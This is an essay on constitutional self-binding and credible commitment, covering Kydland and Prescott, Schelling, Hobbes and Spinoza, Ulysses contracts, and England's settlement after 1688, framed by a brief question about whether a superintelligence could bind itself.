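# Constitutional self-binding by rulers, and whether a superintelligence could do the same

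## Why a ruler gains by limiting his own power

In constitutional self-binding, a ruler or ruling party deliberately limits its own power. A king may give a parliament control over his taxes, a government may hand interest rates to a central bank that it cannot instruct, and a dominant party may accept a court that can strike down its decrees. Economists and political scientists have studied such limits mainly as a remedy for distrust. A ruler who can do as he pleases can also break his promises, and people who know this hesitate to lend him money, invest in his territory or fight on his side. He may therefore gain more by giving up some of his freedom than by keeping all of it.

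The standard example of a ruler gaining by limiting his own power is England after 1688, when Parliament gained a say over the Crown's finances. Other rulers have announced limits that few people believed, or that lasted only until they became inconvenient. The historical question is which limits people believed, and why. A newer question is whether any of those reasons would hold for a mind that no one could overrule. A unitary superintelligence would be such a mind. It would be one AI system, or many copies acting as one agent, far more capable than all humans together and without a rival. The definition includes copies because software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

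### A loan to a king

When creditors lend to a merchant, they count on being able to take him to court if he refuses to pay. But a king may have appointed the judge. Even if he sincerely promises to repay, his promise can be worth little because nothing outside his own will enforces it.

Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 for a war, and having the money now is worth 130 to him. A lender will provide it if he expects 110 back, so the king would gain 20 and the lender 10. If the king defaults, he loses 50 because other lenders turn him away for some years. Repaying leaves him 130 − 110 = 20, and defaulting leaves him 130 − 50 = 80, so he would default. The lender can work this out in advance, so he refuses the loan and neither of them gains.

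Now the king accepts a council that controls part of his revenue and would withhold 70 from him after a default. Defaulting would cost him 50 + 70 = 120 and leave him only 10. He prefers to repay, and the lender sees that he will and makes the loan.

| | Without the council | With the council |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the king of breaking his word | 50 | 120 |
| King's gain if he borrows and repays | 20 | 20 |
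| King's gain if he borrows and defaults | 80 | 10 |
| What the lender does | Refuses | Lends |
| What the king ends up with | 0 | 20 |

The council has taken away the king's most profitable option, a default worth 80, and this leaves him 20 better off. He could never have collected the 80 without the council, because no lender who understood his position would have lent to him. He also never pays the 120.

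The king repays only if breaking his word costs him more than the 110 he would save. A council able to withhold 50 would raise that cost to 100, and the lender would still refuse. A ruler can thus give up a good deal of power and gain nothing if the penalty is still too small to change others' minds.

The king's promise in the second case is a credible commitment, meaning that others have good reason to expect him to keep it when the time comes. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, extended the point from loans to whole economies. They argued that the more likely a sovereign is to rewrite property rights for his own benefit, the lower the return people expect from investing, and the less they invest. In their account, a ruler who wants growth has to establish the right rules and also persuade people that he will not revise them.

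### Why a sincere plan comes undone

The king in the example is sincere when he asks for the loan, because at that moment his best plan is to borrow and repay. Once he has the money, the lender has already decided, and repayment no longer serves the king's aims, even though those aims have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow once others have acted on it.

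Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, stated the idea in general form. They illustrate it with a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people do build there, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the protection. A law against building on the plain would have spared it the expense. Patents address a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but if inventors expect the state to allow this, they will invent less.

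The formal argument takes two periods. Let *S* be whatever the government wants to maximise, π₂ its policy in the second period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what the public does in the first and the second. When the second period arrives, *x*₁ has already happened, and the government chooses π₂ as though that choice had no effect on it. But the public chose *x*₁ while looking ahead to π₂. The best plan therefore takes account of an extra term:

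(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)

The first factor is how much expected future policy affects what people do now. The second is how much their present behaviour matters to the government, directly and through its later effects. In the loan, the first factor is how much the prospect of default affects the lender, and the second is how much the king needs the money. If either were zero, the king could wait until the loan came due to decide whether to repay, and lose nothing. Neither is zero, but a king who decides case by case leaves their product out of his calculation.

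Kydland and Prescott say the problem does not come from short-sightedness, since their policymaker weighs the effect of each decision on the entire future but has no way to make his later self respect the expectations on which people are acting now. Bad intentions are not the cause either. Stokey (2003) observes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why citizens complain of a greedy despot, but Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott mainly applied their argument to inflation, which is how it came to shape central banks.

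### The power to bind oneself

The king's remedy was self-binding, or precommitment, which means deliberately removing or penalising some of one's own future options. The economist Thomas Schelling described the logic two decades before Kydland and Prescott. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he called it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Game theorists adopted the idea from him. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

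Schelling illustrates this with a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If he just declares that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

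In the house sale, one side gains at the other's expense. Schelling treated promises separately because a promise lets two parties strike a bargain that would otherwise fail. He pointed to an odd item in textbook lists of corporate privileges, the "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, since the other side would have no recourse. The king's council helps him in a similar way.

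As with the house, the loan requires that the other party can see the commitment and that the person who makes it can't escape it. If the lender has never heard of the council, he still puts the cost of default at 50 and refuses, and the king has given up his freedom for nothing. If the king can buy the councillors' silence for 5, default costs him only 55, and a lender who suspects this also refuses. Schelling noticed the same weakness in the bet, because the seller might find the third person and pay him a modest sum to cancel it. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, since someone would have to bring them all into the negotiation. The parties must also be able to see whether the bargain has been kept, or tie it to something they can see. A lender can tell whether he has his 110 but would struggle to tell whether a king had ruled "moderately".

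Self-binding has costs too. Schelling warned that a commitment can lock two parties into positions from which neither can retreat. In *The paradox of power*, Alexander Mechanick (2026), a commentator on American government, disputes the claim that a president gains power by ignoring rules, but he also holds that a state can bind itself so tightly that it stops functioning. He also describes a case in which a government office was willing to bind itself but lacked the legal power to do so. The American office that awarded semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS programme offered contracts that left their administration to the government's discretion. Some applicants were uneasy and wanted courts to apply the "reasonableness" standard of ordinary commercial contracts, but the office's lawyers concluded that it had no authority to accept a stricter standard than the one in general administrative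 law.

### Character, future dealings and enforcers

People may keep a promise they would profit from breaking because of their character, because they value future dealings that a breach would ruin, or because another party (an enforcer) is able and willing to keep the limit in force. These reasons fail in different circumstances.

Character is the simplest reason for a ruler to repay a loan, and the hardest for others to check. A king who considers default a disgrace worse than losing 110 needs no council to hold him to his promise. But the lender cannot be sure of his motives, and a less scrupulous king would say the same things. The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule trace the fear of executive abuse to this kind of uncertainty, which leads others to constrain a leader or withhold powers they would otherwise have granted. Mechanick compares a colleague who always keeps her word with one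 who treats promises as loose predictions, and thinks honesty is beneficial in the long run even without outside enforcement. That may be right among colleagues who meet daily and learn each other's habits, but the record of rulers is less encouraging. North and Weingast wrote that they had very seldom observed a ruler who secured trust merely by setting a precedent of responsible behaviour, in good part because the strain of paying for government eventually drove rulers to break their agreements.

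An interest in future dealings is a less demanding reason to keep a promise, because the promiser need only be prudent. It accounts for the 50 in the example. It can also support lending without a council if the sums are small. A lender who advances 40 and asks for 44 back is safe, because defaulting would cost the king more than it saved. Schelling recommended breaking large bargains into small ones for this reason, so that neither side has much at risk. This does not help a king who needs 100 at once to pay an army.

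This interest weakens when the promiser stops needing the other party. North and Weingast cite the historian John Veitch's work on medieval states, which generally honoured their debts but made some major repudiations once they had a second, more plentiful source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants expanded their operations, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances. The interest also weakens in emergencies, because a king who may lose his throne this year cares little about his credit in ten years' time. If war reduces the value he puts on future loans from 50 to 10, then even with the council he loses only 80 by defaulting, down from 120, and he defaults. To guarantee repayment in wartime, the council would have to be able to withhold more than 100 by itself. North and Weingast concluded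 that institutions supplement reputation rather than replace it, and matter most when reputation fails.

The economist Mancur Olson, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), traced the same weakness to how far ahead a ruler looks. An autocrat secure in his rule has good reason to protect his subjects' property, because he taxes what it yields. But an autocrat who thinks only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its value. Subjects therefore had a financial reason to want their king to live long.

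An enforcer could hold a ruler to his word whatever his character and however short his time horizon. Olson argued that an absolute ruler has no such enforcer, because an autocrat can by definition overrule every judge and other source of power in his society. His promises are therefore "never completely credible". In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had gone further and denied that a sovereign could bind himself at all.

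If no outside party can force the strongest one to respect a limit on its power, the limit has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every party able to break it finds it worthwhile to keep. North and Weingast made this their test of a successful constitution. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models how such a limit could arise without an existing state. A leader rules an island that yields an income *R* per unit of time, and he must defeat challengers who arrive at random at an average rate λ. To win battles he needs captains, who fight only if they expect to be paid afterwards, but once he has won he is tempted to keep the money.

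Myerson first considers an absolute leader, who deals with each captain separately. If he cheats a captain, that captain will not fight for him again, but the others never hear of it. The prospect of losing a fighter restrains the leader enough that he can credibly promise to pay a small force, but not a large one, because each captain would suspect him of quietly cutting the payroll. Myerson proves that such a leader would always be better off if he could commit to a larger force than he can credibly maintain.

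The ruler needs a court, in the old sense of a place where his chief supporters, the captains, regularly meet. There they learn how he treats each of them, and if he cheats one, all of them stop trusting him. He can then keep the whole income, but only until the next challenger arrives and finds him undefended. Cheating is therefore worth *R*/(δ + λ) to him, where *R* is the income, δ is the rate at which he discounts the future, and λ is the rate at which challengers arrive. He pays everyone as long as ruling with a paid force is worth more than that. The captains are willing to fight for him because they can bring him down if he cheats them.

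The model is deliberately simple, and Myerson offers it as reasoning about origins, not as a test against the historical record. Its result also depends on the leader needing his captains. A leader who could win his battles alone would lose nothing if they left, so their court could not constrain him.

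## Ulysses at the mast, and whether a sovereign can bind itself

Myerson's captains could hold their leader to his word because he needed them to win battles. A ruler who needs nobody would have to bind himself, and writers who ask how anyone could do that usually begin with the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

### The captain and the crew

In Book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe tells him he can hear it and live if he stops his men's ears with wax and has them lash him to the mast, with orders to tie him more tightly if he begs for release. Ulysses explains this to the men beforehand. When the singing starts, he longs to be freed and, since the men can't hear him, signals by frowning. They row faster, and Eurylochus and Perimedes add more rope. Once the ship is out of range, the men take out the wax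 and untie him.

Ethicists and lawyers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which someone instructs others to hold him to a decision, whatever he says later. Ulysses gave his order with a clear head and wanted to cancel it once he heard the Sirens. He depended on his crew to bind him and keep him bound. He could not have tied his own hands and feet, and a single sailor could have freed him. The men tied the knots, ignored his signals, kept the ship moving and decided when to let him go. Someone had to judge when the singing had faded, though Homer doesn't explain how men with wax in their ears could do so.

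The crew make good enforcers because they outnumber Ulysses, the song can't tempt them, and they would probably die with him if the ship turned towards the Sirens. The wax also keeps them from hearing anything he might say to change their minds. This makes the arrangement reliable but also dangerous, because if Ulysses had spotted a reef ahead, the crew would have taken his warning for an effect of the song.

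Later in the same book, the crew bind themselves only by an oath. Ulysses wants to sail past the island where the sun god keeps his cattle, but the crew insist on landing, and he gives way because he is outnumbered. He makes them swear to leave the animals alone. Contrary winds then trap them for a month and the food runs out. While Ulysses sleeps, Eurylochus persuades the others to slaughter the best cows, telling them that he would rather drown than starve. The sun god could have them punished afterwards, but nobody on the island could stop them. The strength that let the crew hold Ulysses at the mast and save him from the Sirens also let them overrule him about the landing.

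### "He that can bind, can release"

Unlike Ulysses, a sovereign can, at least in law, dismiss the crew. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a sovereign therefore cannot bind himself. Nobody can be bound to himself, he wrote, "because he that can bind, can release". The sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is the only legislator, and only a law can repeal a law, so he alone can repeal his own. Since he can free himself from any law that troubles him whenever he likes, Hobbes concluded, he is already free of it.

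Suppose the king who wanted to borrow 100 has no council and instead passes a law requiring himself to repay. He could repeal the law with only a little embarrassment, so the lender would still refuse.

The French jurist Jean Bodin had similarly argued in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576) that a prince can no more give himself a law than he can give himself a command. But he held that a contract between a prince and his subjects obliges both sides, so the prince may not cancel it without their consent. A contract therefore binds the prince more firmly than a rule he makes for himself, because someone else holds the right to release him. Yet Bodin gave subjects no right to resist a prince who broke his contract, and he left the punishment to God, so a lender would have had a just grievance but no way to collect the debt.

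Hobbes did not want anyone to have such means because, as Eisgruber (2012) summarises his view in *Democracy and Disagreement*, a single absolute sovereign could settle any dispute and so secure peace. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes added that whoever sets the laws above the sovereign also sets a judge above him, with power to punish him. That judge would then be the real sovereign and would need a judge of his own, and so on without end. This argument is a serious difficulty for any attempt to restrain a ruler by placing a higher ruler over him. It has less force against Myerson's court, where the captains restrain their leader without outranking him.

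The weaker step in Hobbes's case is the claim that the sovereign can be free whenever he likes. Ulysses gave the order that tied him to the mast, and by Hobbes's reasoning he could withdraw it, but his crew kept him tied. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) opens its chapter on constitutions with a passage from the Dutch philosopher Spinoza, who used the story to defend limits on kings. Spinoza argued that the fundamental laws of a state count as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that violates those laws are obeying him, as the crew obeyed Ulysses. He also pointed to the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal an established law.

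Spinoza's source for this is the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel. King Darius signs a decree that anyone who prays to a god or man other than him during the next thirty days will be thrown to the lions. His officials have devised it to destroy Daniel, a rival whom the king favours. Darius spends a day looking for a way to save him, but gives in when the officials remind him that no royal decree can be changed. The decree holds because the officials insist on it to serve their own ends.

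Hobbes could reply that Darius might have replaced the officials. If he could have, the decree limited him only as long as he put up with it. So Hobbes and Spinoza differ less about logic than about whether a king who wants to be untied will find someone to do it.

### Can a parliament bind its successors?

Lawyers meet the same puzzle when a parliament tries to pass a law that no later parliament can repeal. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used an example from theology to distinguish two kinds of unlimited power. An omnipotent God might have the same powers at every moment, and so be unable to reduce them, or he might be able to do anything, including give up his omnipotence for good. Hart called the first kind of power continuing and the second self-embracing. A parliament with continuing power can never bind its successors, while one with self-embracing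 power can bind them on a particular subject but can't later undo it.

Neither idea contradicts itself, so logic alone can't show which kind of parliament a country has. Hart thought it depended on the rule that judges and officials actually follow when they decide what counts as law. British judges and officials have followed the continuing version. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 answers to self test questions* gives the orthodox doctrine that Parliament can make or unmake any law and that no Parliament can bind the next. Under the European Communities Act 1972, British courts came to give European law priority over Parliament's own statutes, which looked to some like a lasting surrender of power. In 2018 Parliament passed an ordinary Act to repeal the 1972 Act.

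A parliament might instead provide that only a referendum can repeal a certain charter, and claim that it has merely redefined "Parliament" for this one subject to include the voters as well as the members. Hart conceded that no sharp line separates redefining a parliament from binding it. If a later majority repeals the charter without a referendum, judges must decide whether the repeal is law. If they reject it and officials follow them, the entrenchment has worked. If they accept it, the referendum clause had little force. Under Hart's analysis, then, a sovereign's binding itself is not the impossibility Hobbes thought it was, but whether the limit holds depends on what people other than the legislators do.

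### Elster's change of mind

Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, has held both of the main views about constitutions and self-binding. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he described binding oneself as making one decision now to raise the chance of carrying out another later. The first decision also had to set off some process in the outside world, as when a smoker walks into the mountains without cigarettes instead of just resolving to be strong. Elster came close to claiming that constitutions are devices of this kind. He suggested that voters who choose a government at fixed intervals protect themselves against their own impulsiveness.

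Elster withdrew much of this in his *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), crediting a critical remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." Elster found the remark too stark, but he now thought it closer to the truth than his earlier idea that "self-binding is the essence of constitution-making". He noted that Ulysses had himself tied up, "but he also put wax in the ears of the rowers", so Ulysses restricted his crew as well as himself, and only he heard the song.

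Elster had two doubts about constitutions as self-binding. They may bind people other than those who write them, as when an assembly drafts rules that will mostly hamper its opponents or successors. The English settlement after 1688 may be such a case, if Parliament imposed limits that the Crown did not choose. Constitutions may also fail to bind anyone. An individual can entrust his will to something outside himself, but *Ulysses Unbound* finds nothing comparable outside a society, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even these can only make it harder to break a commitment. Rules that are easy to amend also give little protection, but making them very hard to amend may one day stop a country from saving itself.

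James Madison complained in the *Federalist Papers* that "parchment barriers" gave weak protection against ambitious branches of government. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson takes up this complaint and asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses. He wonders, for example, why a popular president would respect limits that stop him from doing what he and most of the country want. Elster's doubts leave that question open, because a constitution can steer events only if someone with power has reason to go along with it.

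### Which self should prevail?

Elster's later book gives another reason why the story suits nations badly. A person may be divided, but one part of him usually plans for the long run and can restrain the others. Society, he wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id", so no group within it can always claim to be the clear-headed part. A single king is closer to Ulysses, because the same man makes the promise and later regrets it, but he has difficulty finding a crew that will keep him bound when he orders them to release him.

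The legal theorist Stephen Holmes had earlier defended constitutional limits on different grounds. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks how the consent of the governed can be squared with a convention that settled matters two centuries earlier, and answers that some limits create the power they seem to restrict. He compares constitutions to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also let them be understood. Voters likewise can't decide anything until some rule has settled who may vote and how to count the votes. A generation that inherits such rules can govern without first having to settle them, much as the king's council enabled him to borrow.

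Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, thinks the comparison with Ulysses misdescribes the people whom a constitution restrains. Ulysses clearly judged better when he gave the order than he did under the Sirens' spell. But citizens who want to change an entrenched right are seldom under any spell, and may have thought about it as hard as the framers did. Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, imagines a woman torn between religious views who settles on one, locks away her books on theology and gives the key to a friend. Later her doubts return and she asks for it back. A friend who refuses would be taking one side in her argument with herself, unlike someone who keeps car keys from a drunk. David Estlund, a political philosopher, stresses that Waldron's point is partly moral, since Waldron holds that people not only disagree about rights but can do so reasonably.

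Waldron argued that a vote does not make a constitutional right democratic, since a people could also vote for something undemocratic. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends precommitment theories against this objection by setting out conditions that such rights must meet to count as democratic. Eisgruber objects that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of constitutional self-government are. Majority rule also seems open to Waldron's argument from disagreement, since people can reasonably disagree about it too. Holmes seems right about the rules that make voting possible, but Waldron has the better case where the dispute is over what a right means.

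Their debate is mainly about legitimacy, which a lender may care little about. He wants to know whether the council will withhold the money, and it could do that without democratic legitimacy. But Waldron's argument also matters for credibility, because a judge who comes to think the earlier decision was a mistake has a reason to stop enforcing it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer they can tell easily, because he has told them in advance exactly what he will ask for and why they should ignore it.

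### A Ulysses contract in a hospital

Psychiatry has a working version of this arrangement in the psychiatric advance directive, in which a person sets out while well how others should treat her in a later crisis. Someone with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she feels splendid, spends her savings and refuses all help. She can write down the warning signs and ask to be admitted to hospital when they appear, even if she objects at the time. Dutch law has provided for such self-binding directives since 2008, and a judge has to authorise the compulsory treatment.

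The signed directive takes effect only if other people act on it. A relative or a nurse has to notice the signs, clinicians have to admit her against her protests, and the judge has to agree. Each may face Pelc's question, since a patient who refuses treatment may be ill or may have changed her mind, as she is entitled to do while well. They try to answer it by assessing whether she can still make the decision for herself. She can rely on them because she has no authority over them. If she could replace the judge and dismiss the doctors, the directive would protect her only until she became ill enough to use that power.

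### Binding without a crew

A ruler who can replace his judges still has some ways to bind himself. Elster's chapter on individuals, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists the methods people use to restrict their own choices. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay access to them, or avoid learning about them. Some of these methods need no second party. The Roman philosopher Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters that hostile or neutral men had sent to his defeated rival Pompey. Caesar burned the letters so that he would have no chance to grow angry at the writers.

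Caesar had no superior, but he could not recover the letters once he had burned them. Hobbes's rule that whoever can bind can release therefore fails when release would mean undoing a physical event. But a ruler can bind himself this way only if the temptation depends on something he can destroy, and a king cannot make default impossible by burning anything. For the burning to reassure them, the letter-writers also had to believe that no copies survived.

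A ruler may also be divided, so that one part can stop another. In a single person the restraining part may be habit or shame, and outsiders have trouble judging its strength. An AI able to rewrite its own aims might change itself more thoroughly than any king could, though outsiders would still have to check what it had done. In a state the parts can be separate bodies, such as a king and a parliament who must both agree before the law changes. Either can block the other, but the division doesn't stop them from breaking a promise they both regret.

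Self-binding thus needs a second party, a physical obstacle or a divided self, and a legal text alone supplies none of these. It can name a judge but can't make him refuse an order, and it can require two bodies to agree but can't stop one from sending soldiers against the other. It can, however, let everyone know in advance which commands to disobey, as Ulysses did with his crew before their ship reached the Sirens.

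## What England changed after 1688

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, already lived under laws that limited them. Parliament had to approve new taxes, and in 1624 it banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades. The kings still got round these limits for much of the century. They were short of money and could dismiss many of the people who might have stopped them.

### A Crown short of money

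People expected the king to "live on his own", paying for the government out of his estates and customary dues. In 1617, according to figures that North and Weingast reproduce, the Crown had an income of £450,000 and spent £486,000. It filled such gaps by selling land, which reduced its later income from rent. Elizabeth I had sold a quarter of the Crown's lands, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest.

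The Crown also borrowed from people who could not safely refuse. In 1617 James raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. A year later he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He forced further renewals in the following years without paying interest. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. When Charles I demanded a forced loan in 1626, officials imprisoned some of the leading refusers and conscripted others for service abroad. Since these were nominally loans, the king did not need Parliament's consent.

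The Stuarts also raised money by selling monopolies. Patents had begun as a way to encourage inventions, but the Stuarts sold them for established trades such as soap and starch. A man who had built up a soap works could find that someone else had bought the sole right to make soap. North and Weingast consider this worse than a 100 per cent tax on profits, because it also wiped out his existing investment. Buying favours from the king was also risky. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, but he sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

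The victims could go to court, but the king could dismiss judges at will. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616 and Charles dismissed Chief Justice Crew in 1627, both for ruling against the Crown. Even if the ordinary courts ruled against him, the king could still win in the Star Chamber, a court made up largely of his own councillors. Parliament offered him taxes in return for limits on these practices. He usually refused, and without those taxes he looked harder for money elsewhere.

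The quarrel led to civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and eleven years without a king. Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and it stayed abolished when Charles II took the throne in 1660.

### The Stop of the Exchequer

Charles II could still decide whom to pay. London's goldsmith-bankers lent to the Exchequer, the royal treasury, in return for orders that entitled them to repayment out of future taxes. In 1672 England joined France in a war against the Dutch, partly because Charles had promised Louis XIV he would do so in the secret Treaty of Dover (Eynon Smart, *Stop on the Exchequer*, 1972). He needed a fleet, and the bankers would lend no more, so he suspended payment on the orders they held and spent the taxes on the war. The debt was slightly over £1 million, about a year's tax revenue according to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*.

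This was the default the lender feared in the example of the king's loan. Charles judged that a year's taxes were worth more than the bankers' goodwill. He later gave them long-term debt in exchange for their orders, but he and James II left much of the interest unpaid. According to *Diary of a Default*, a chapter of Moshe Milevsky's *The Day the King Defaulted* (2017), the affair did not end until 34 years after the Stop, when the government merged the bankers' claims into the national debt.

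The political scientist Gary Cox points out in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) that Charles repudiated loans that rested on his word alone but spared those that Parliament had authorised. This gave lenders reason to treat the two kinds of loan differently.

In the 1680s the Crown tried to control Parliament by replacing many towns' charters with ones that favoured its supporters in elections. In the middle of the decade these towns returned 104 members, and only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep the Catholic James off the throne. But James II then turned on the Tories who had supported him. In 1688 leading men of both parties backed William of Orange, the Dutch husband of James's Protestant daughter Mary. William landed with an army, and James fled.

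### The settlement

On 13 February 1689 the Lords and Commons presented William and Mary with a declaration that listed James's abuses and the rights of his subjects, then offered the couple the throne. In December Parliament enacted it as the Bill of Rights. The king could no longer suspend laws, raise money or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliaments were to meet "frequently", but the Act did not specify how often.

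The Act sets no penalty for a king who taxes without consent. The only clause that releases subjects from their allegiance concerns a monarch who is, or marries, a Catholic. But the Act does require "all Officers and Ministers whatsoever" to serve the king in accordance with the declared rights. A king would have to act through these people, and Parliament had told them which orders to refuse. Cox sees a similar use in the ban on a peacetime army, since a king who meant to crush Parliament by force would have to break the law early in his preparations, which would give his opponents time to organise.

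Money restrained William more directly. Charles II and James II had received the customs, a major part of their income, for life. Parliament granted them to William for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. Each time a grant expired, he stood to lose over a fifth of his revenue unless he made a new bargain.

Cox measures the change by asking how much of a king's income Parliament could cut off, and how soon. Let *T* be the yearly income that will lapse in *n* years unless Parliament renews it, *P* the income that is permanent, and *r* the yearly rate at which the king discounts the future. Parliament's threat, as a share of his income, is then worth

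*T* / (*P* + *T*) × 1 / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

William had about £2.9 million a year. Cox counts £0.7 million of it as permanent and assumes that the other £2.2 million could lapse in a year. With *r* at 10 per cent, the threat of losing that £2.2 million is worth £2 million, or 69 per cent of William's income, compared with 7 per cent for James II. The estimate for William is cautious, because some of his grants ran for less than a year and Cox counts as permanent some income that William acquired only later.

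Parliament took control of borrowing in the same way. Under one early Act, people could lend the Crown up to £370,000 on the security of a new tax. Anyone who lent beyond that limit got no official order for repayment and ranked behind those who had one. William resisted a larger bargain until 1693, when he badly needed money for his war with France and his grant of the customs was about to expire. He then accepted long-term loans that Parliament authorised and backed with taxes. From 1698 a separate fund covered the shortfall when a tax brought in too little. Cox argues that Parliament had gained a right to veto new public debt, which it exercised without ever writing it into a statute.

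In 1694 the government needed another large loan and invited the subscribers to incorporate as the Bank of England. The Bank could not lend to the Crown or buy Crown land without Parliament's consent. It also handled the government's loan accounts, so a king who stopped paying interest on one loan would damage the institution he needed for the next. The historian Macaulay observed that the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once if it no longer received interest from the government.

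Also in 1694, Parliament passed the Triennial Act, officially the *Meeting of Parliament Act 1694*, which required the king to hold a Parliament at least once every three years and limited each Parliament to three years. William had vetoed an earlier version, according to British Culture's *Triennial Act of 1694*, an entry in a wiki at Ruhr University Bochum. Parliament had imposed a similar duty on Charles I in 1641, but the *Triennial Parliaments Act 1664* repealed that law as an affront to the Crown. The 1664 act still called for a Parliament every three years but provided no way to enforce this, and Charles II ignored it from 1684. William's position differed from Charles II's mainly because he could not go three years without asking Parliament for money.

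The last major measure came out of a crisis over the succession. Princess Anne's only surviving child died in July 1700, leaving no settled Protestant heir after her. On 12 June 1701, William signed the Act that passed the crown to the House of Hanover (Richard Cavendish, *The Act of Settlement*). Among other limits, the Act provided that judges would hold office during good conduct rather than at royal pleasure (the royal family's web page, *The Act of Settlement*). Only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses could then remove a judge. This clause took effect only when the Hanoverians reached the throne in 1714. William had generally appointed judges on these terms already, but the Act did not require him to.

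### Why the limits might enforce themselves

North and Weingast argue that these measures made the government's promises credible because they worked together. A king who wanted to change the terms of a loan or a tax now needed Parliament's consent. Its members represented people with wealth to lose, so they would agree only if the change also served them. The government could still act in an emergency, but the king could not act alone. It was also harder for him to bypass Parliament, since he could no longer make rules by proclamation or live on an independent income, and judges had gained some protection from him.

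But James had also faced laws he disliked. North and Weingast call the new arrangement self-enforcing because the king and Parliament each had reason to keep it. The king had reason to fear breaking it, since Englishmen had executed one king and driven out another within forty years, and the Declaration of Rights spelled out the conduct that might lead them to remove a third. He also benefited financially, because Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes to put the Crown on a sound footing in return for a larger say in government. William therefore had much less need for the forced loans the Stuarts had used, and he could fight France on a scale that no earlier English king could have afforded. Parliament gained regular sittings and a right to audit the king's spending, and it would lose both if the bargain collapsed.

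The threat of removal depended on who controlled the soldiers. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army like those of the French and Spanish kings. A law requiring Parliament's consent for an army therefore protected the other laws.

North and Weingast concede that Parliament's motives were "no more lofty" than the Crown's. Their main explanation for why it didn't begin plundering people itself is that it could not act alone. The settlement had increased the number of veto players, meaning those whose consent is needed to change a policy. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and the courts could protect private rights against both. Parliament had removed a check on itself by abolishing the monarchy after winning the civil war, a mistake it avoided in 1689 by keeping the Crown.

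North and Weingast add that Parliament had destroyed the king's administrative machinery in 1641, so neither side had the officials to run a new system of monopolies, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding one. The Whigs also drew support from merchants who wanted the government to leave their business alone. This reason is weaker because it held only as long as the majority wanted the same thing. The balance between Crown and Parliament was also temporary. North and Weingast say it lasted more than sixty years, and accept that its designers had not foreseen the Crown's decline later in the eighteenth century.

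### Punishing the minister

Cox agrees that the settlement made the Crown more credible but disputes how it did so. In his view, the Stuarts mostly threatened Parliament's rights, and they harmed their subjects' property mainly when it got in the way of their struggle with Parliament. Cox sees Charles II's decision to stop paying his bankers as part of a wider plan to free himself from Parliament. Judges needed secure tenure, he argues, chiefly so that a king could not obtain rulings like the one that cost London its charter in 1683.

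Cox also doubts that consent could prevent default. Suppose the Crown owes 100 and the tax set aside for the loan brings in only 80. The king and Parliament must both agree to raise the missing 20, and if either refuses, the lenders lose it. A veto cannot prevent this, because the default happens if nobody acts. Cox therefore stresses Parliament's power to approve loans in advance, when members could insist on an adequate tax and decide how to spend the money. But Parliament's control over spending would have helped against a default like that of 1672, when the taxes existed and Charles used them for something else.

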